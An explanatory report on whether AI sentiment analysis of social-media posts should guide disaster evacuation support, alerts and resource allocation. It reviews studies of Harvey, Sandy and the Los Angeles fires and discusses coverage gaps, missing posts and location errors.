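# Social-media sentiment in emergency management: reliability and fairness when AI estimates guide disaster resources

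## What it means to use public sentiment in a disaster

Sentiment analysis uses software to judge the feeling a text expresses, usually by labelling it negative, neutral or positive. During a wildfire, hurricane or flood, people post many messages on platforms such as X, Facebook and Reddit, and some researchers propose that emergency agencies score those messages automatically and use the results to help decide what to do. *Sentiment and Social Signals in the Climate Crisis* (Shaeri, Mohammadpour and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field that takes the January 2025 Los Angeles fires as its case study, argues that such analysis can inform policy and improve emergency response. An agency would receive a sentiment estimate, which is a figure for a place and a period, computed from the labels that a model gave to the posts.

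These agencies are mostly small and local. County and city offices handle the immediate response to a disaster, while state and national bodies, such as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), add resources and coordination when local offices can't handle it alone. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) cites figures showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none. Software that reads thousands of posts automatically has obvious appeal for an office that small.

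### Three decisions, taken early

Sentiment estimates could affect three kinds of decision. One is how to provide evacuation support, which is help for people who cannot leave unaided or have not left. It includes buses, transport for disabled people, officers who knock on doors, and shelters. Support is separate from the evacuation order, which in the United States usually comes from a sheriff or another county or city official. Officials from large cities told Greenberg and Anderson that a sheltering programme can take hundreds of staff, and that opening one often depends on when to evacuate and where to send evacuation resources.

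Another decision is public notification, which covers whom to alert, when, in which languages and in what words. Local officials usually make this decision too. The emergency managers in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops named warning as critical to their mission more often than any other function.

The last use of public sentiment is in deciding where to send crews and supplies. The incident commander assigns the fire engines and search teams already there, and coordination centres at county, state or federal level divide what remains among competing incidents. Unlike an alert, which can go to a second neighbourhood without taking anything from the first, an engine sent to one canyon is unavailable in the next. Money also complicates the choice. One official told Greenberg and Anderson that departments in the official's jurisdiction have no shared emergency fund and must each pay for what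 they deploy, so finding resources during an incident takes a good deal of negotiation.

Officials often have to make these decisions with little situational awareness, the term emergency managers use for responders' knowledge of what is happening, where, and to whom. The managers in the workshops named this lack most often as their greatest challenge, whatever the size of their jurisdiction. One from a rural area described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise". The problem is partly that information is scattered across organisations. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, an officer of the US council of the International Association of Emergency Managers, told Daftari (2026), in *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*, that agencies often work in silos and cannot form a complete picture of an incident. Xiao, Yin and Mostafavi (2026), in *CrisiSense-RAG*, point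 out that high-resolution satellite images often arrive after a disaster has peaked, while reports from people on the ground capture the peak itself.

Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, is the standard example of what agencies can miss. Researchers at Rice University's Kinder Institute searched more than a million tweets from two weeks of the disaster and found some 5,200 requests for rescue. According to Security Magazine's *Federal Authorities Missed Nearly Half of Social Media Distress Calls during Harvey* (2018), FEMA missed 46 percent of them, and its analysis after the storm listed many flooded areas as safe. Harvey is good evidence that posts can contain information responders lack, but it is not evidence for sentiment analysis, because the researchers counted requests for rescue rather than expressions of feeling.

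### From posts to a number

The oldest way to score sentiment is with a word list. Someone assigns each word a value, so that "terrible" counts against a text and "safe" counts in its favour, and a program adds up the values. The method is fast and anyone can check it, but it goes wrong easily. A word list will probably score the invented post "Taps dry since Tuesday, but thank God we are all safe" as positive because it contains "thank" and "safe", although the household has no water. Shaeri and colleagues name slang, sarcasm and negation as the usual weak points.

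Machine learning replaced the fixed list with examples. People label a few thousand posts by hand, and a program learns which words and short phrases tend to go with each label. Later neural networks took account of word order. Transformers such as BERT followed. Developers train them on a very large body of text, then adjust them with a much smaller set of labelled posts. A transformer represents each word in the context of the words around it, which helps with a phrase like "not safe". Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, often need no labelled examples. An analyst writes an instruction ("label this post negative, neutral or positive") and the model returns a label, with a reason if asked. Shaeri and colleagues warn that these labels can still reflect biases in the training data or rest on a reading that the post does not support.

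Once every post has a label, an analyst has to reduce the labels to a figure. A common choice is net sentiment:

net sentiment = (positive posts − negative posts) ÷ (positive posts + negative posts)

Net sentiment ranges from −1, when every post that expresses a feeling is negative, to +1, when every such post is positive. If a town produces 30 negative and 10 positive posts in an hour, its net sentiment is (10 − 30) ÷ (10 + 30), or −0.5.

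The formula doesn't show how many people were posting. Three negative posts and one positive post also give −0.5, and so do 3,000 and 1,000. It leaves out neutral posts, and a flat statement such as "tree down across Mill Road" is likely to be neutral. It also counts a resident who is frightened and wants to leave the same as one who is furious with the mayor, since both are negative. Emotion detection, a finer version of the method, tries to distinguish fear from anger or grief.

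### Feeling, attention, report and need

Much of the confusion about sentiment in disasters comes from failing to distinguish sentiment, attention, factual reports and need. Sentiment is the feeling a text expresses. Attention is how much people post about an event or place, whatever they feel about it. A factual report is a statement that someone could check, such as "the road is blocked" or "a man is trapped on the roof at this address." Need is the help that people in a place require, whether or not anyone posts about it.

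A single post, such as "Trapped on our roof on Elm Street, please hurry, I'm terrified", can express fear, add to the count of posts about the flood, report a fact with a location, and provide evidence of need. A rescue team could act on the report and the address without the fear, but not on the fear alone. Attention and need can also occur separately. A celebrity's burning house can draw attention from many people a thousand miles away who need nothing, while a nursing home that has lost power and phone service may need help urgently and post nothing. A sentiment estimate for the nursing home's street would then depend on whatever its neighbours happened to post.

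Smith, a specialist in FEMA's external affairs office, made a similar distinction in *Mapping the Social Media Journey of Disaster Survivors*, a set of slides from about 2017. The slides divide what the office called social listening into two forms. "Public perception" includes the public's tone or emotional state and its opinion of FEMA's role. "Operational" listening includes weather reports, resource shortfalls and the state of critical infrastructure. The slides also treat the volume of posts separately from their sentiment.

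Need is the hardest of the four to get from posts, and practitioners seem to agree. Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025), in *Engage and Mobilize!*, surveyed 153 emergency professionals in the United States and Europe during 2022 and asked how valuable social media could be for four aspects of situational awareness. Most respondents gave the highest rating to learning the extent of a disaster, its impact, and what other agencies were doing, but not to working out what resources victims need. Purohit and colleagues suggest that this may only be because feeding and sheltering people is a specialised job, whereas everyone in a response wants to know how far the water has spread. That is plausible, and the respondents were volunteers, more than a third of them from Portugal. Still, they were least enthusiastic about the use most closely tied to deciding who gets help.

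### What agencies use in 2026

Social media is already a routine tool for emergency agencies. In a survey by Purohit and colleagues, more than three quarters of respondents said that their agencies used it daily or weekly. The most common use was talking to the public, and fewer than a fifth of responses listed continuous monitoring as a purpose. The barrier that respondents chose most often was a lack of staff or management support (36 percent), followed by unverified information (29 percent).

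AI tools for analyzing posts are also in use, though in fewer places. Several participants in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops, held from December 2025 to March 2026, already had AI-enabled social media dashboards. Most of these participants were from state agencies, national nonprofits, or populous counties and cities. The workshops produced a list of 40 promising uses for AI, including monitoring traditional and social media and matching needs with resources. Measuring public feeling is not listed separately.

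There are many AI products for emergency management, but far less evidence about them. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a study for the research organisation RAND, identified 1,179 AI products, from 717 companies, that could support the work. They concluded that most state and local offices remain in the earliest stages of adoption. The RAND team worked almost entirely from public information and did not observe which products agencies use or how well they perform. Flynn-Nevins cautioned in the interview with Daftari that vendors' demonstrations often rely on controlled scenarios and clean data.

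The fullest public account of how an agency monitors posts for operations comes from FEMA. A legal notice from its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), *Operational Use of Publicly Available Social Media Internet Sources for Situational Awareness* (2016), described staff in watch centres who search public posts by keyword and hashtag. They were generally not to post or interact with users. If they found someone in mortal danger, they could pass that person's name and location to first responders, though Nextgov's *FEMA tunes into social media for operations* (2016) stressed that the programme was not meant as a virtual 911. The notice covers reports and pleas for help, but does not mention scoring sentiment or using it to allocate resources.

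Public sentiment was handled by a different office, external affairs. Smith's slides list the benefits of listening as giving survivors a voice, spotting rumours and improving the agency's communications. Gibbons's *Hurricane Dorian Social Listening Report 9/4/19 1730 EDT* (2019), an email from an external affairs analyst, shows that the practice was still running in September 2019, as the hurricane neared the Carolinas. The attached report's file name ends in "Evening", which suggests more than one report a day. FEMA has therefore paid attention to the public mood for years, on this evidence mainly to decide what to tell people.

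Federal inventories of AI add only a little, because their counts do not show what each tool does. DHS (2025) counts ten AI uses at FEMA. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the department's 2025 inventory lists 238 uses across all its branches, 86 of them in law enforcement. DHS (2025) does list one potentially relevant tool, Sentiment Analysis and Topic Modeling (SenTop), but marks it as no longer in use.

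As far as the public record shows, allocating disaster resources by sentiment is still a proposal. None of the material reviewed here describes an agency that sends buses, crews or supplies to a place because software scored its posts as negative. Such cases may still exist, because the DHS inventory covers only DHS, counties and cities make most of the decisions, and a dashboard that displays sentiment could influence a manager without anyone writing it down.

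### A tool that sorts reports

Some of the newest research focuses on factual reports rather than sentiment. CrisisSense-LLM, a language model from Texas A&M University, assigns each post three labels: the type of event, whether the post is informative, and the type of humanitarian information it contains. The last label has 16 possible values, including requests or needs, infrastructure damage, and missing or found people. The value closest to a feeling is "sympathy and support".

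In *CrisisSense-LLM*, an early version of the study, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe how they retrained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on more than 60,000 disaster tweets that people had already labelled. They rewrote each tweet as an instruction with its correct answer, then had the eight best saved versions of the retrained model vote on each label. On 1,453 test posts, the system got all three labels right 63.8 percent of the time, so more than 500 posts had at least one mistake. Llama 2's chat version, without the retraining, got 4.27 percent. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the chat version often failed to answer in the required format. The kinds of posts the system mislabelled matter more for the decisions described above. It recognised requests and needs well but did poorly on posts about displacement and evacuation.

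The journal version appeared in May 2026. In November, Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) reported that the system was still under development and that no one had used it during an active disaster. The team next aims to build an AI agent that emergency staff could question in conversation.

A tool that finds posts reporting trapped people raises familiar questions about accuracy, but it has a clear use, because someone should go and look. Using sentiment is harder to justify. Suppose two neighbourhoods are in the path of the same fire, and one has a net sentiment of −0.6 while the other is near zero. An emergency manager might reword the alert to the first, guessing that residents there are confused or do not trust the order to leave. The manager might instead call a fire station there to ask what is happening. Or the manager might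 move a bus from the second neighbourhood to the first, leaving people in the second with less help because they had posted more calmly or had not posted. Should an estimate of feeling change who gets help, and if so, how?

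## What posts can tell emergency managers

Supporters of using social posts in disasters usually cite their speed first. An inspector has to reach the street, and smoke or cloud can block a satellite's view, but anyone with a phone can describe a fire as it approaches. One afternoon in September 2020, Loran Hughes, an amateur astrophotographer in southwest Oregon, tweeted a picture of a dark plume, writing "These are not clouds" and adding that it was wildfire smoke. Four days later, the Almeda fire destroyed more than 2,600 houses, including one owned by Hughes's relatives. Maryland Today's *To Fight Wildfires, Look to Social Media, UMD Researcher Says* recounts the episode in an article about a University of Maryland method for collecting such posts. Gregory Baecher, an engineer who worked on the method, told the magazine that responders need data "not for next year's planning but for today".

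*Space-Time Dependence of Emotions on Twitter after a Natural Disaster* recommends tweets with a known location as a free and quick supplement to health surveys. But access to Twitter data has recently been restricted, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tales of the 2025 Los Angeles Fire*, list among the reasons researchers have turned to Reddit. Filtering tweets can also be slow. Mihunov, Jafari and colleagues (2022), in *Disaster Impacts Surveillance from Social Media with Topic Modeling and Feature Extraction*, searched tweets from Hurricane Harvey for damage to infrastructure and warn that removing the irrelevant ones takes a lot of time.

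A river gauge measures water and a satellite detects heat, but neither can show whether residents understood or believed an evacuation order. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) make this point about remote sensing in *Investigating disaster response through social media data and the Susceptible-Infected-Recovered (SIR) model*. Just after an alert, a burst of fear or anger in posts might show a county office that the alert has gone wrong while there is still time to send a better one.

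That argument is reasonable, but, as with the rescue requests during Harvey, evidence that posts are informative does not show that their sentiment is. For each study, it therefore matters whether the result came from the feeling in the posts or from their number, topic or location, and whether an agency could have obtained the result during the disaster.

### Counting posts

Some of the earliest successes did not need sentiment analysis. *Using Twitter Data to Monitor Natural Disaster Social Dynamics* describes a system that treated every Twitter user as an earthquake sensor. It used features such as keywords and word count to decide whether a tweet was about an earthquake, then estimated the earthquake's centre. The system's developers reported a 96 percent probability of detecting an earthquake correctly.

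Hurricane Sandy, which reached New Jersey in October 2012, provided a much larger test. In *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity*, Kryvasheyeu and colleagues (2016) examined tweets from 50 US metropolitan areas before, during and after the storm. People tweeted more about the hurricane the closer they were to its path, and the number of tweets per person correlated strongly with economic damage per person. Dividing by population matters because big cities would otherwise rank highest on almost any count. The team then checked the findings against a wide range of other disasters.

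This is good evidence that attention is a rough guide to damage. In their abstract, Kryvasheyeu and colleagues link damage to activity and make no such claim about the feeling in the tweets, so their finding isn't evidence for sentiment. Economic damage also differs from need, since an expensive house adds more to the total than a cheap one, and a tenant who has lost everything may add very little.

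Smithsonian Magazine's *Twitter May Be Faster Than FEMA Models for Tracking Disaster Damage* presented the Sandy result as a possible gain in speed. An agency could count tweets within hours, but the researchers established the correlation afterwards, when they had damage figures to compare with the tweets. A related study, *Performance of Social Network Sensors during Hurricane Sandy* (2015), found that well-connected users, because of their positions in the network, became aware of the storm up to 26 hours earlier than others.

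### Topics that spread like a disease

Ma and colleagues studied what people were tweeting about and how quickly each topic spread, rather than only counting tweets. They collected tweets containing the word "wildfire" from 2 September to 4 October 2020, when fires were burning across California, Oregon and Washington. Of 932,325 tweets, they could assign 151,682 to a place, and only 36,963 of those were original rather than repeats. Almost no one had shared a GPS position, so the location was usually the home town on the user's profile. A Portland resident tweeting about a fire in California would count towards Portland.

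A program converted each original tweet into a list of numbers representing its meaning and sorted the tweets into 50 clusters. Two of the researchers read examples from each cluster and grouped the relevant ones under six topics. Health impact, damage and evacuation accounted for 88 percent of the tweets on the six topics. Hughes's tweet, which mentioned smoke, went under health impact.

The next step borrowed a standard model of epidemics. It divides N users into S, who might take up a topic; I, who are tweeting about it; and R, who have lost interest. Three equations describe how the groups change:

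dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which a topic spreads and γ is the rate at which people drop it. For health impact in Portland, the best fit was β = 2.65 and γ = 2.04 per day, with a peak of 348 active users about 12 days after the start. Ma and colleagues treat a β above 1 as the sign of an outbreak. In the standard model, the test is instead whether β is greater than γ, because a topic dies out if people drop it faster than they take it up. β is greater than γ for all six topics in Portland, Seattle and Los Angeles.

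The model's main attraction is that it lets emergency managers compare a small city with a large one. The estimated number of users tweeting about evacuation peaked at 527 in Portland and 38 in Salem, which was closer to the Santiam fire. But Portland had 12,423 users in the discussion and Salem had 436, so the peak share was about 4 percent in Portland and 9 percent in Salem. Some of the counts are very small, such as the peak of seven people tweeting about humanitarian aid in Salem.

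Emergency managers probably could not have used the method in its published form during the fires. The researchers fitted each city's curve to 32 daily observations, so the estimate of a mid-September peak depended on tweets from late September and October. On 8 September, when the Santiam fire began, an analyst would have had about a week of data. Maryland Today describes the method as working in real time, but also reports that Zihui Ma, who developed it, still plans to refine it for live use.

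Posts are worth monitoring only if an agency learns something from them that it didn't already know, or learns it sooner. Evidence that tweets matched events doesn't establish this. Evacuation tweets rose when officials issued large evacuation orders, which shows that people were talking about real events, but officials already knew about the orders.

Ma and colleagues chose to study topics rather than sentiment. They argue that sentiment may be a poor measure of what people do in a disaster, and that it lacks a baseline, since residents of one town may sound negative all year, whether or not there is a fire. Wildfires had also been relatively neglected. *Natural Language Processing, Social Media, and Epidemic Modeling for Wildfire Response*, a Maryland dissertation that Baecher supervised, reports in its abstract that a review of 324 articles from 2011 to 2022 on language software and disaster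 posts found a gap in the software's application to wildfires.

### Incidents and movements

Language models can now turn large numbers of posts into a written briefing. Belcastro, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models*, tried this on the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in northern California in 2018 and nearly destroyed the town of Paradise. They used tweets from a public collection that people had labelled by hand. In the simple version, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the whole file and asked it to write a report. In the fuller version, smaller models first labelled each tweet for features such as sentiment, emotion, type of event and place. A program then used those labels to choose a sample for GPT-4o to summarise (about 100 tweets for the report on topics).

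The fuller version left out much less than the simple one. Its topic report mentioned 87 percent of the topics in the Camp Fire tweets, compared with 48 percent for the simple version, and its opinion report reflected 96 percent of a sample of opinions, compared with 22 percent. Its report for police covered about eight of ten known incidents in Paradise, compared with six. Results varied between disasters, and for Houston during Hurricane Harvey even the fuller version included only 46 percent of incidents. A second OpenAI model scored the reports, and people checked its work on the Camp Fire. The scores measure whether a report mentioned something rather than whether it was true.

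For the opinion report, the program used sentiment to select tweets that represented positive and negative views. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because the fuller version also gave GPT-4o a short, selected list instead of the whole file. Belcastro and colleagues wrote that report for the media. For the police report, the program selected tweets that described an incident and named the city, without using their sentiment. A police dispatcher would presumably want the same kind of tweets. The test also took place years after the fire, so it doesn't show how the system would handle posts arriving by the minute.

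Facebook data can include users' locations as well as their posts. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2026) used no posts to study the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025. It used mobility data, which are aggregated records of device movements. Every eight hours, Facebook's parent company, Meta, counts the users with location services switched on in each map square measuring 2.4 kilometres on a side. The researchers compared those counts with the average for the 45 days before the fires. If a square usually held 200 users and 80 remained, its estimated evacuation rate would be 60 percent.

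They then flagged the 11 squares where the building damage rate exceeded the evacuation rate. Nine were around the Eaton fire, including a group in west Altadena. Residents there received their first evacuation order at 3:25 a.m., more than nine hours after the fire started, and at least 15 of the fire's 17 deaths occurred in that area. The flagged squares also tended to have more socially vulnerable residents.

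This is the wildfire studies' most useful finding for planning evacuation support, and it came from location data alone. It was retrospective, because the damage figures came from inspections after the fire. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agencies could follow the population counts in real time, which might help in a fire that lasts for days. In west Altadena, however, a single eight-hour block of counts would have covered most of the time between the first flames and the order to leave.

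### Where sentiment fits best

Zhou and colleagues came closest to studying feeling itself. They gathered 385 Reddit posts and 114,879 comments about the Los Angeles fires, from 1 January to 7 February 2025, and kept about 44,000 after cleaning. They found no relevant discussion before the fires began on 7 January, although forecasters had accurately predicted the windstorm and fire danger. Discussion of practical matters such as fire operations, health and damage peaked within two to five days, as the fires reached their full extent. Users linked most often to Watch Duty, where volunteers and responders relay news from radio scanners and official sources, so many comments may have been passing on what responders already knew.

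The researchers labelled the discussion for narratives such as blame and heroism, and separately for grief and mental health risk, because they considered plain sentiment labels too crude. Of the 40,688 posts and comments in this part of the study, 65 percent carried the grief label and 48 percent the mental health risk label.

Those shares are not counts of grieving people. Comments made up nearly all of the data, and the researchers labelled 29 clusters of them rather than each comment. The cluster on air quality and health was labelled for both grief and mental health risk, so a comment asking which mask to buy would apparently count as a sign of both. A cluster about evacuating by car or bus got neither label, so an agency that ranked topics by distress would have put the discussion of buses near the bottom.

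Tracking distress after a disaster is still one of the better uses for this kind of analysis. Surveys usually happen afterward and depend on memory, whereas posts record emotions as people express them. *A novel surveillance approach for disaster mental health* recommends social media as a complement to surveys, which seems the right role. Posts could suggest when distress is rising and where to ask more questions, but they can't diagnose anyone. Recovery services run long enough that an analysis taking some weeks can still help. Survey research after Sandy linked post-traumatic stress to older age and to the number of disaster-related stresses a person had faced, and posts don't reliably show either one.

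Another promising use is finding warnings that people don't understand. After a county sends an alert, an analyst could compare the posts that mention it with posts from the same area an hour earlier, which would deal with part of the baseline problem, and then read the negative posts about the alert. If several residents are frightened because they can't tell whether their street is in the zone, the county can send a map. If the posts show no problem with the warning, the analyst will have spent only a few minutes reading them.

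Sentiment analysis would still miss some of the confusion. A model would probably label "Does Zone 12 include Elm Street?" as neutral, although it is the kind of post the analyst wants to find. None of the wildfire studies tested whether sentiment analysis can identify a confusing warning. The nearest evidence is in the Camp Fire report for police, which noted survivors' frustration with a chaotic evacuation, gridlocked roads and poor planning. Those complaints could help improve the next evacuation plan, but they came too late to improve that one.

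An angry response to an evacuation order may mean that people distrust it and intend to stay, which a public information officer would want to know. It may also mean that they are leaving as told but blame the electricity company for the fire. Blame appeared in about three quarters of the Reddit material that Zhou and colleagues labelled for narratives, marked by words such as "mayor", "edison" and "drone". A sentiment score can help someone find such posts, but they have to read them to tell whether a different message would help.

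### Why feeling is a weak proxy for need

When emergency managers use sentiment to decide who gets a bus or a fire engine, it reflects the need of someone in danger only if that person knows about the danger, can post, chooses to, and expresses a feeling that a model labels correctly. People can still be in severe need when any of these conditions fails.

People who don't know that a fire is approaching won't post about being afraid of it. This likely happened in West Altadena, where many residents were presumably asleep in the hours before the 3:25 order. People can just as easily lose the ability to post. Sandy left more than 8.5 million people without power, some of them for weeks. Even in good conditions, some groups post far less than others.

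People who do post may also sound calmer than their situation warrants. One Reddit user in the Los Angeles study, who was eight months pregnant, wrote that she felt very lucky her house was still standing, then wrote about the polluted air and water she expected to live with for years. A model could easily label her post positive.

People who need no help can also post with strong feeling. In one example tweet printed by Belcastro and colleagues, the writer offers sympathy to Camp Fire victims. In another, the writer angrily asks why troops are at the border instead of fighting the fires. Their system labelled the first tweet positive and the second negative, and assigned both to California. Together the two tweets would give the state a net sentiment of zero, although neither writer reported any danger or asked for help.

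To justify using sentiment to allocate resources, researchers would need to show that adding it improves predictions of need based on the number, topic and location of posts. They would have to test those predictions against an independent measure of need, such as rescues or requests for transport. None of the wildfire studies did this.

A lack of posts is the hardest case to interpret. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Response Disparities in California Wildland-Urban-Interface (WUI) Cities Using the Compartmental Model*, used the epidemic model to score 109 Californian cities for "awareness" during the 2020 fires, and proposed putting such scores on a crisis dashboard. They had to leave out cities with too few tweets. Among the rest, Altadena scored low, which they interpreted as lower public awareness. But residents may have known about the fires and talked to their neighbours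 instead of tweeting. The score would have been the same whether residents did not know about the fires and needed a stronger warning, or knew but could not leave and needed transport.

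## Whose posts are counted

A score like Altadena's also depends on how many residents' posts reach the analyst. To be counted, an affected person must use the platform the analyst is searching, have power and a signal, and choose to post. The post must then contain one of the analyst's search words, be public, and give some clue to where it came from. Each step excludes a share of the people who remained after the previous one.

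Take two invented towns, A and B, where the same fire has affected 10,000 people each and done equal harm. In Town A, 30 percent of those people use the platform, 20 percent of the users post once about the fire, and an analyst can locate 10 percent of the posts:

10,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 60 posts

In Town B, 15 percent use the platform, 8 percent of the users post, and the analyst can again locate 10 percent:

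10,000 × 0.15 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 12 posts

Town A yields five times as much data as Town B because its people are twice as likely to use the platform and its users are two and a half times as likely to post. Coverage, the number of usable, locatable posts from a place relative to the people affected there, is 6 posts per 1,000 people in Town A and 1.2 in Town B. If the fire then cuts mobile service to half of Town B, its count could fall to 6 posts just as its need grows.

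With so few posts, Town B's net sentiment is also less stable. Suppose two thirds of the posts in each town are negative and the rest positive, so both towns score −0.33. If one positive post in Town B had been negative instead, the town would score −0.50. The same change in Town A would move its score only to −0.37.

### Who uses what, and who posts

Only one American adult in ten uses X every day, according to a Pew Research Center survey that Gottfried and Park (2025) describe in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*. The percentages of adults who visited three platforms daily in early 2025 were:

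| Group | Facebook | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52 | 24 | 10 |
| Aged 18–29 | 49 | 47 | 18 |
| Aged 65 and over | 45 | 5 | 4 |
| White | 54 | 19 | 9 |
| Black | 44 | 31 | 13 |
| Hispanic | 55 | 38 | 12 |
| Lower income | 58 | 31 | 10 |
| Upper income | 45 | 14 | 11 |
| Urban | 49 | 28 | 10 |
| Rural | 57 | 25 | 8 |

Use of X varies far more by age than by race or income. Black and Hispanic adults are, if anything, slightly more likely than White adults to use it daily, and income makes almost no difference. If few posts come from a poor neighbourhood during a disaster, low use of X is probably not the main reason.

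Rural adults are less likely to use some platforms. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 14 percent of rural adults said they used X, compared with 21 percent of urban adults. Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, reached 11 percent of rural adults and 23 percent of suburban adults. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, where researchers looked for posts about the Los Angeles fires, compared with 15 percent of people with a high school education or less. Figures for language and disability are harder to find. Gottfried and Park's numbers for Asian adults cover only English speakers, and their breakdown does not include disability.

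Many people with social media accounts rarely post. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 49 percent of adult social media users in the United Kingdom now post, share or comment, down from 61 percent in 2024. Ofcom changed its method between the two surveys, so the size of the fall is only indicative. Some of the people it interviewed had stopped posting, and others preferred posts that disappear, such as Instagram Stories. Analysts also cannot see private messages, such as those sent on WhatsApp, which about a third of American adults use. Black and Hispanic adults are more likely to use it than White adults.

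An analyst can also miss public posts by searching for the wrong words. The Maryland researchers who modelled the 2020 fires collected tweets containing "wildfire", which would leave out "ash all over the car, can we go home yet?" and anything that said only "incendio". Esparza, Farahmand and colleagues (2022) measured a similar problem in *Examining Data Imbalance in Crowdsourced Reports for Improving Flash Flood Situational Awareness*, using calls to 311, the non-emergency city hotline. After Tropical Storm Imelda flooded Houston in 2019, only 407 of 1,615 flood-related reports were in the category "Flooding", and the rest were under drainage, storm debris and crisis cleanup. In New York after Hurricane Ida in 2021, 80 percent of the relevant reports were under "Sewer".

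### Gaps during a disaster

The most direct evidence of whose posts are missing during a disaster comes from Hurricane Harvey. *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2019) found that communities with more disaster-related Twitter use generally had better social and geographical conditions.

Samuels and Taylor (2019) studied the worst-hit parts of Houston in *Applied Methodology for Identifying Hurricane-Induced Social Media Signal Changes in Vulnerable Populations*. They divided the city into hexagons and kept those with at least one destroyed building and some tweets before the storm. They then compared each day's tweets during the flood with the normal level in early August. Hexagons with more people who were over 65, disabled or without a car tended to have fewer tweets than normal. The correlations were modest (the strongest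 was around −0.28) and appeared three to five days after the heaviest rain. The link was less consistent for residents with limited English.

A correlation between places cannot show which residents stopped tweeting, or why. Samuels and Taylor also used the number of vulnerable people rather than their share of the population, so a crowded hexagon would rank high on several measures. One explanation they offer is that people on low incomes often get online through free Wi-Fi at work or in cafes, which close in a storm.

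Enenkel, Martinez Sáenz and colleagues (2018) were more hopeful about the Harvey tweets. In *Social Media Data Analysis and Feedback for Advanced Disaster Risk Management*, they mapped hurricane tweets per resident by ZIP code area and argued that the map could serve as a preliminary estimate of damage at almost no cost. They relied on the correlation from Hurricane Sandy rather than a new comparison with damage from Harvey. They also acknowledge that researchers have not established which users represent the general population. The two findings are compatible, because tweets can track damage across a region and still fail to reflect it in the neighbourhoods with the most older or disabled people.

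The pattern by race and income is less regular than usually described. Esparza and colleagues compared 311 reports with federal damage claims, accounting for population and several social measures. In New York, census tracts with larger minority populations sent fewer reports than expected, and tracts with more single parents sent more. In Houston, tracts with more single parents sent fewer, poorer tracts sent more, and minority share made no clear difference. Together these measures explained about 7 percent of the variation in Houston and 22 percent in New York.

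The results also depended on the size of the map areas. In Houston, poorer census tracts had more reports of flooded roads on the navigation app Waze, but poorer block groups, which are smaller, had fewer. The damage claims may be incomplete too, since the researchers suspect that some minority neighbourhoods filed few claims because they had little flood insurance. If an agency checks posts against claims, both could therefore underrepresent the same neighbourhood.

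*Analyzing public response to wildfires* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports another exception. It used the epidemic model of tweets and found higher "awareness" scores in Southern Californian cities with larger Hispanic populations. An agency that assumed a fixed shortfall for every Hispanic neighbourhood and adjusted its figures upwards could make them less accurate, so it would do better to measure coverage locally.

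### When a place goes quiet

A sudden drop in posts can mean that everyone has left safely, that people are stuck at home with no power and flat phone batteries, or that they are in too much danger to post. During Hurricane Sandy, about half of New York's deaths were on Staten Island, where there was little Twitter activity.

"How do we hear the silence?" Rachel Samuels asked in an interview with Georgia Tech, where she was a doctoral student. Her team tested whether a fall in tweets could itself indicate damage. They divided nine cities hit by hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Nate in 2017 into hexagons of 10 square kilometres, and calculated for each one:

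deviation = (tweets during the storm − usual tweets) ÷ standard deviation of usual tweets

A deviation of −2 means tweets have fallen by twice their normal variation. The team then ranked the hexagons in two ways. The first put the biggest increases at the top, as a search for bursts of activity would. The second ignored the sign, so a large fall ranked as high as a large rise. On the day of the worst damage, the second ranking matched federal assessments of building damage better, with a significant correlation in seven of the nine cities.

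The result was clearest in the Florida Keys, where the places that lost the most tweets tended to have the worst damage, with a correlation of −0.31 between deviation and damage. An agency searching only for bursts of tweets would have looked in the wrong places. In Houston, both rankings were only weakly related to damage. The test also measured damage to buildings rather than harm to people. More than six million people evacuated for Irma, so a badly damaged street in the Keys with few tweets may well have been empty.

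A lack of posts is informative only where people normally post. If a neighbourhood averages ten posts an hour, and posts arrive independently, an hour with none should occur by chance about once in 22,000 hours. At an average of one post an hour, more than a third of all hours would be empty. Town B could lose power and its posting activity could look much the same as on any other night. Samuels and Taylor had to exclude hexagons without earlier tweets for a similar reason, so even this method leaves out the places with the least data.

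An agency needs other information, such as outage maps and crew reports, to work out why the number of posts from an area has fallen. Mobility data would help, but phones without power disappear from those records too, so a blackout could look like an evacuation.

### Placing a post on a map

The most precise clue to a post's location is a tag with coordinates from the user's phone, but Esparza and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 1.5 percent of tweets carry a location tag. The tag records where the phone was, so an evacuee writing about her house from a motel 80 miles away would count towards the motel's town.

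Location tags can also be wrong. Samuels's team planned to include Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, but dropped it after finding that too many tweets sent after the storm were wrongly tagged as coming from there. Without that check, people on the island might have appeared to be tweeting even though it had lost almost all its power and communications.

Software can instead look for place names in the text and match them to a map. This can find the place a post is about, wherever its author is, but hundreds of towns have an "Elm Street". Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Ethical Risks of Analyzing Crisis Events on Social Media*, warn that name-recognition software is also less accurate for some groups than others. Researchers have found that it identifies women's names less accurately than men's, and suspect similar problems for other groups. Most languages have no such software.

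That leaves the user's profile, the main source of locations in the Maryland study. A profile gives a home town at best, and the person in trouble may not be the one posting. During Harvey, a photograph of elderly residents sitting in a flooded Texas nursing home spread on Twitter. PreventionWeb's *Social media mobile phone data in disaster management* reports that the man who posted it lived in Florida. A program that relied on his profile would have counted the distressed post toward Florida instead of the flooded Texas town.

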